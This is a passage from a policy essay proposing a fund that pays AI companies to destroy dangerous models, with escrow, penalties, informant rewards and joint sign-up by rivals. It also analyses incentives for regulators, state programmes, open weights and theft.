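| Escrow | A bank holds the money and releases it in stages | One side gets what it wants and walks away |
| Repayment | A company that cheats returns the price and pays a penalty | The company keeps a hidden copy |
| Informants | Anyone who exposes a hidden copy gets a share of the repayment and penalty | People who know about the copy stay silent |
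| No rebuilding | The company and its successors may not train or buy any model with the same skill | The company replaces Heron with a similar model |
| Joint entry | The contract takes effect only once named rivals have signed | A rival takes the company's customers and its lead |

The price rule leaves out Heron's income from break-ins. If the fund also replaced that income, or paid more for more dangerous models, the company could get a higher price by making Heron better at attacking computers. The falling offer is modelled on Germany's coal auctions, where companies that waited faced a lower maximum price. The rule will sometimes produce an offer that is too low, because a company may value Heron for reasons that don't appear in its accounts. The government then has to let the company keep the model or issue an order.

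Escrow addresses the dispute over who goes first. Suppose the government pays the full price of $200 million to a bank at the start, so that it can't change its mind later. The bank releases $100 million once inspectors have watched the company destroy every declared copy, and the rest over the next four years if no other copy turns up.

That keeps the company honest only if it could lose enough by cheating. Suppose a hidden copy is worth $50 million and has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. If the company would forfeit the whole $200 million, cheating has an expected cost of $40 million and is still worthwhile. Adding a $100 million penalty raises the expected cost to $60 million, so the company does better to delete the copy. The company should deposit the penalty in escrow too, because it couldn't pay if it went bankrupt.

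Rewards for informants make discovery more likely. The US securities regulator pays qualifying informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects. At 10 percent of $300 million, an informant here would get $30 million. If two employees know about the hidden copy, the company would have to offer them more than $60 million in total to keep quiet, which is more than the copy is worth. Rewards don't help if a founder hides a drive alone. An employee could also plant a copy and report it, so the fund should pay only after investigators work out who made the copy. Scher and colleagues warn that, between states, such rewards might look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Their draft also offers informants asylum.

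Private regulators who inspect AI companies need a reward that does not depend only on catching unsafe ones. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators who choose how thoroughly to inspect, and companies that see this choice before deciding whether to act safely. If regulators earn money only by catching unsafe companies, thorough inspection makes the companies behave well, so there is nobody to catch and the regulators have no reason to stay thorough.

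Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators for every inspection, except when they miss something they should have caught. Suppose the fee is $3 million and a thorough inspection costs an extra $1 million. A regulator that thoroughly inspects an honest company makes $2 million under this rule, but would lose $1 million if it were paid only for catching a problem. The rule depends on someone eventually finding what regulators missed, so the government needs its own checks as well as informants.

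The fund can pay less per model if rival companies sell together. If Osprey's owner sells alone, it loses $4 billion because its customers go to a rival with an equally good model. If the only such rival sells too, and half of each company's customers go back to that company's older models, each company loses $2 billion. The fund can then retire both models for the $4 billion it would have paid for one. The last company to sign could still demand extra, so the fund should use the same price rule for everyone and withdraw the offer on a fixed date. The companies would also need protection from competition law.

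The scheme should include foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. Critics of a joint moratorium argue that each state would still gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, stopping the development of superintelligence is in a state's own interest. If those conditions hold, the fund might need to pay very little. If they don't, states that join together don't have to stop alone, but each can still try to cheat after signing.

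### The scheme applied to four holders

The contract works best for a company with a closed model, which can deposit a penalty and has future business to lose if it cheats. Even then, the fund is unlikely to get the company's best model at a reasonable price. It is more likely to get a shelved model that the company doesn't plan to repair, or an older one with a dangerous skill that is still rare.

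With a state programme, the contract fails at the baseline declaration, because a state that won't admit to having a model can't list its copies, and an informant would be committing treason. Escrow could still hold a payment between governments, but no court could easily force a state to return money it had already spent. Two rival states could each retire a model they no longer needed, or agree to limit chips, which both sides can count. A small state without a programme might agree not to start one in return for access to a safe model.

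Published weights do not qualify under the contract. Plan A doesn't look for existing copies either, but it would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. A purchase fund could act earlier by paying a developer to keep its next model's weights private for a year, under a contract signed before training starts. A developer might falsely claim that it had planned to publish the model, so the fund should consider only developers with a record of publishing similar models.

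The fund should never pay a thief. Suppose an attempt to steal Heron costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. If the fund would pay $100 million for the stolen copy, each attempt brings in $10 million on average, so the offer makes theft profitable even if nobody else wants the model. The fund could instead reward informants who lead the police to the thief, as long as they had no part in the theft. But if the thief has passed copies of Heron on, an arrest won't recover them. The fund could also cut the price it pays the company if someone steals Heron before the company deletes it, which would give the company a reason to guard the weights until then.
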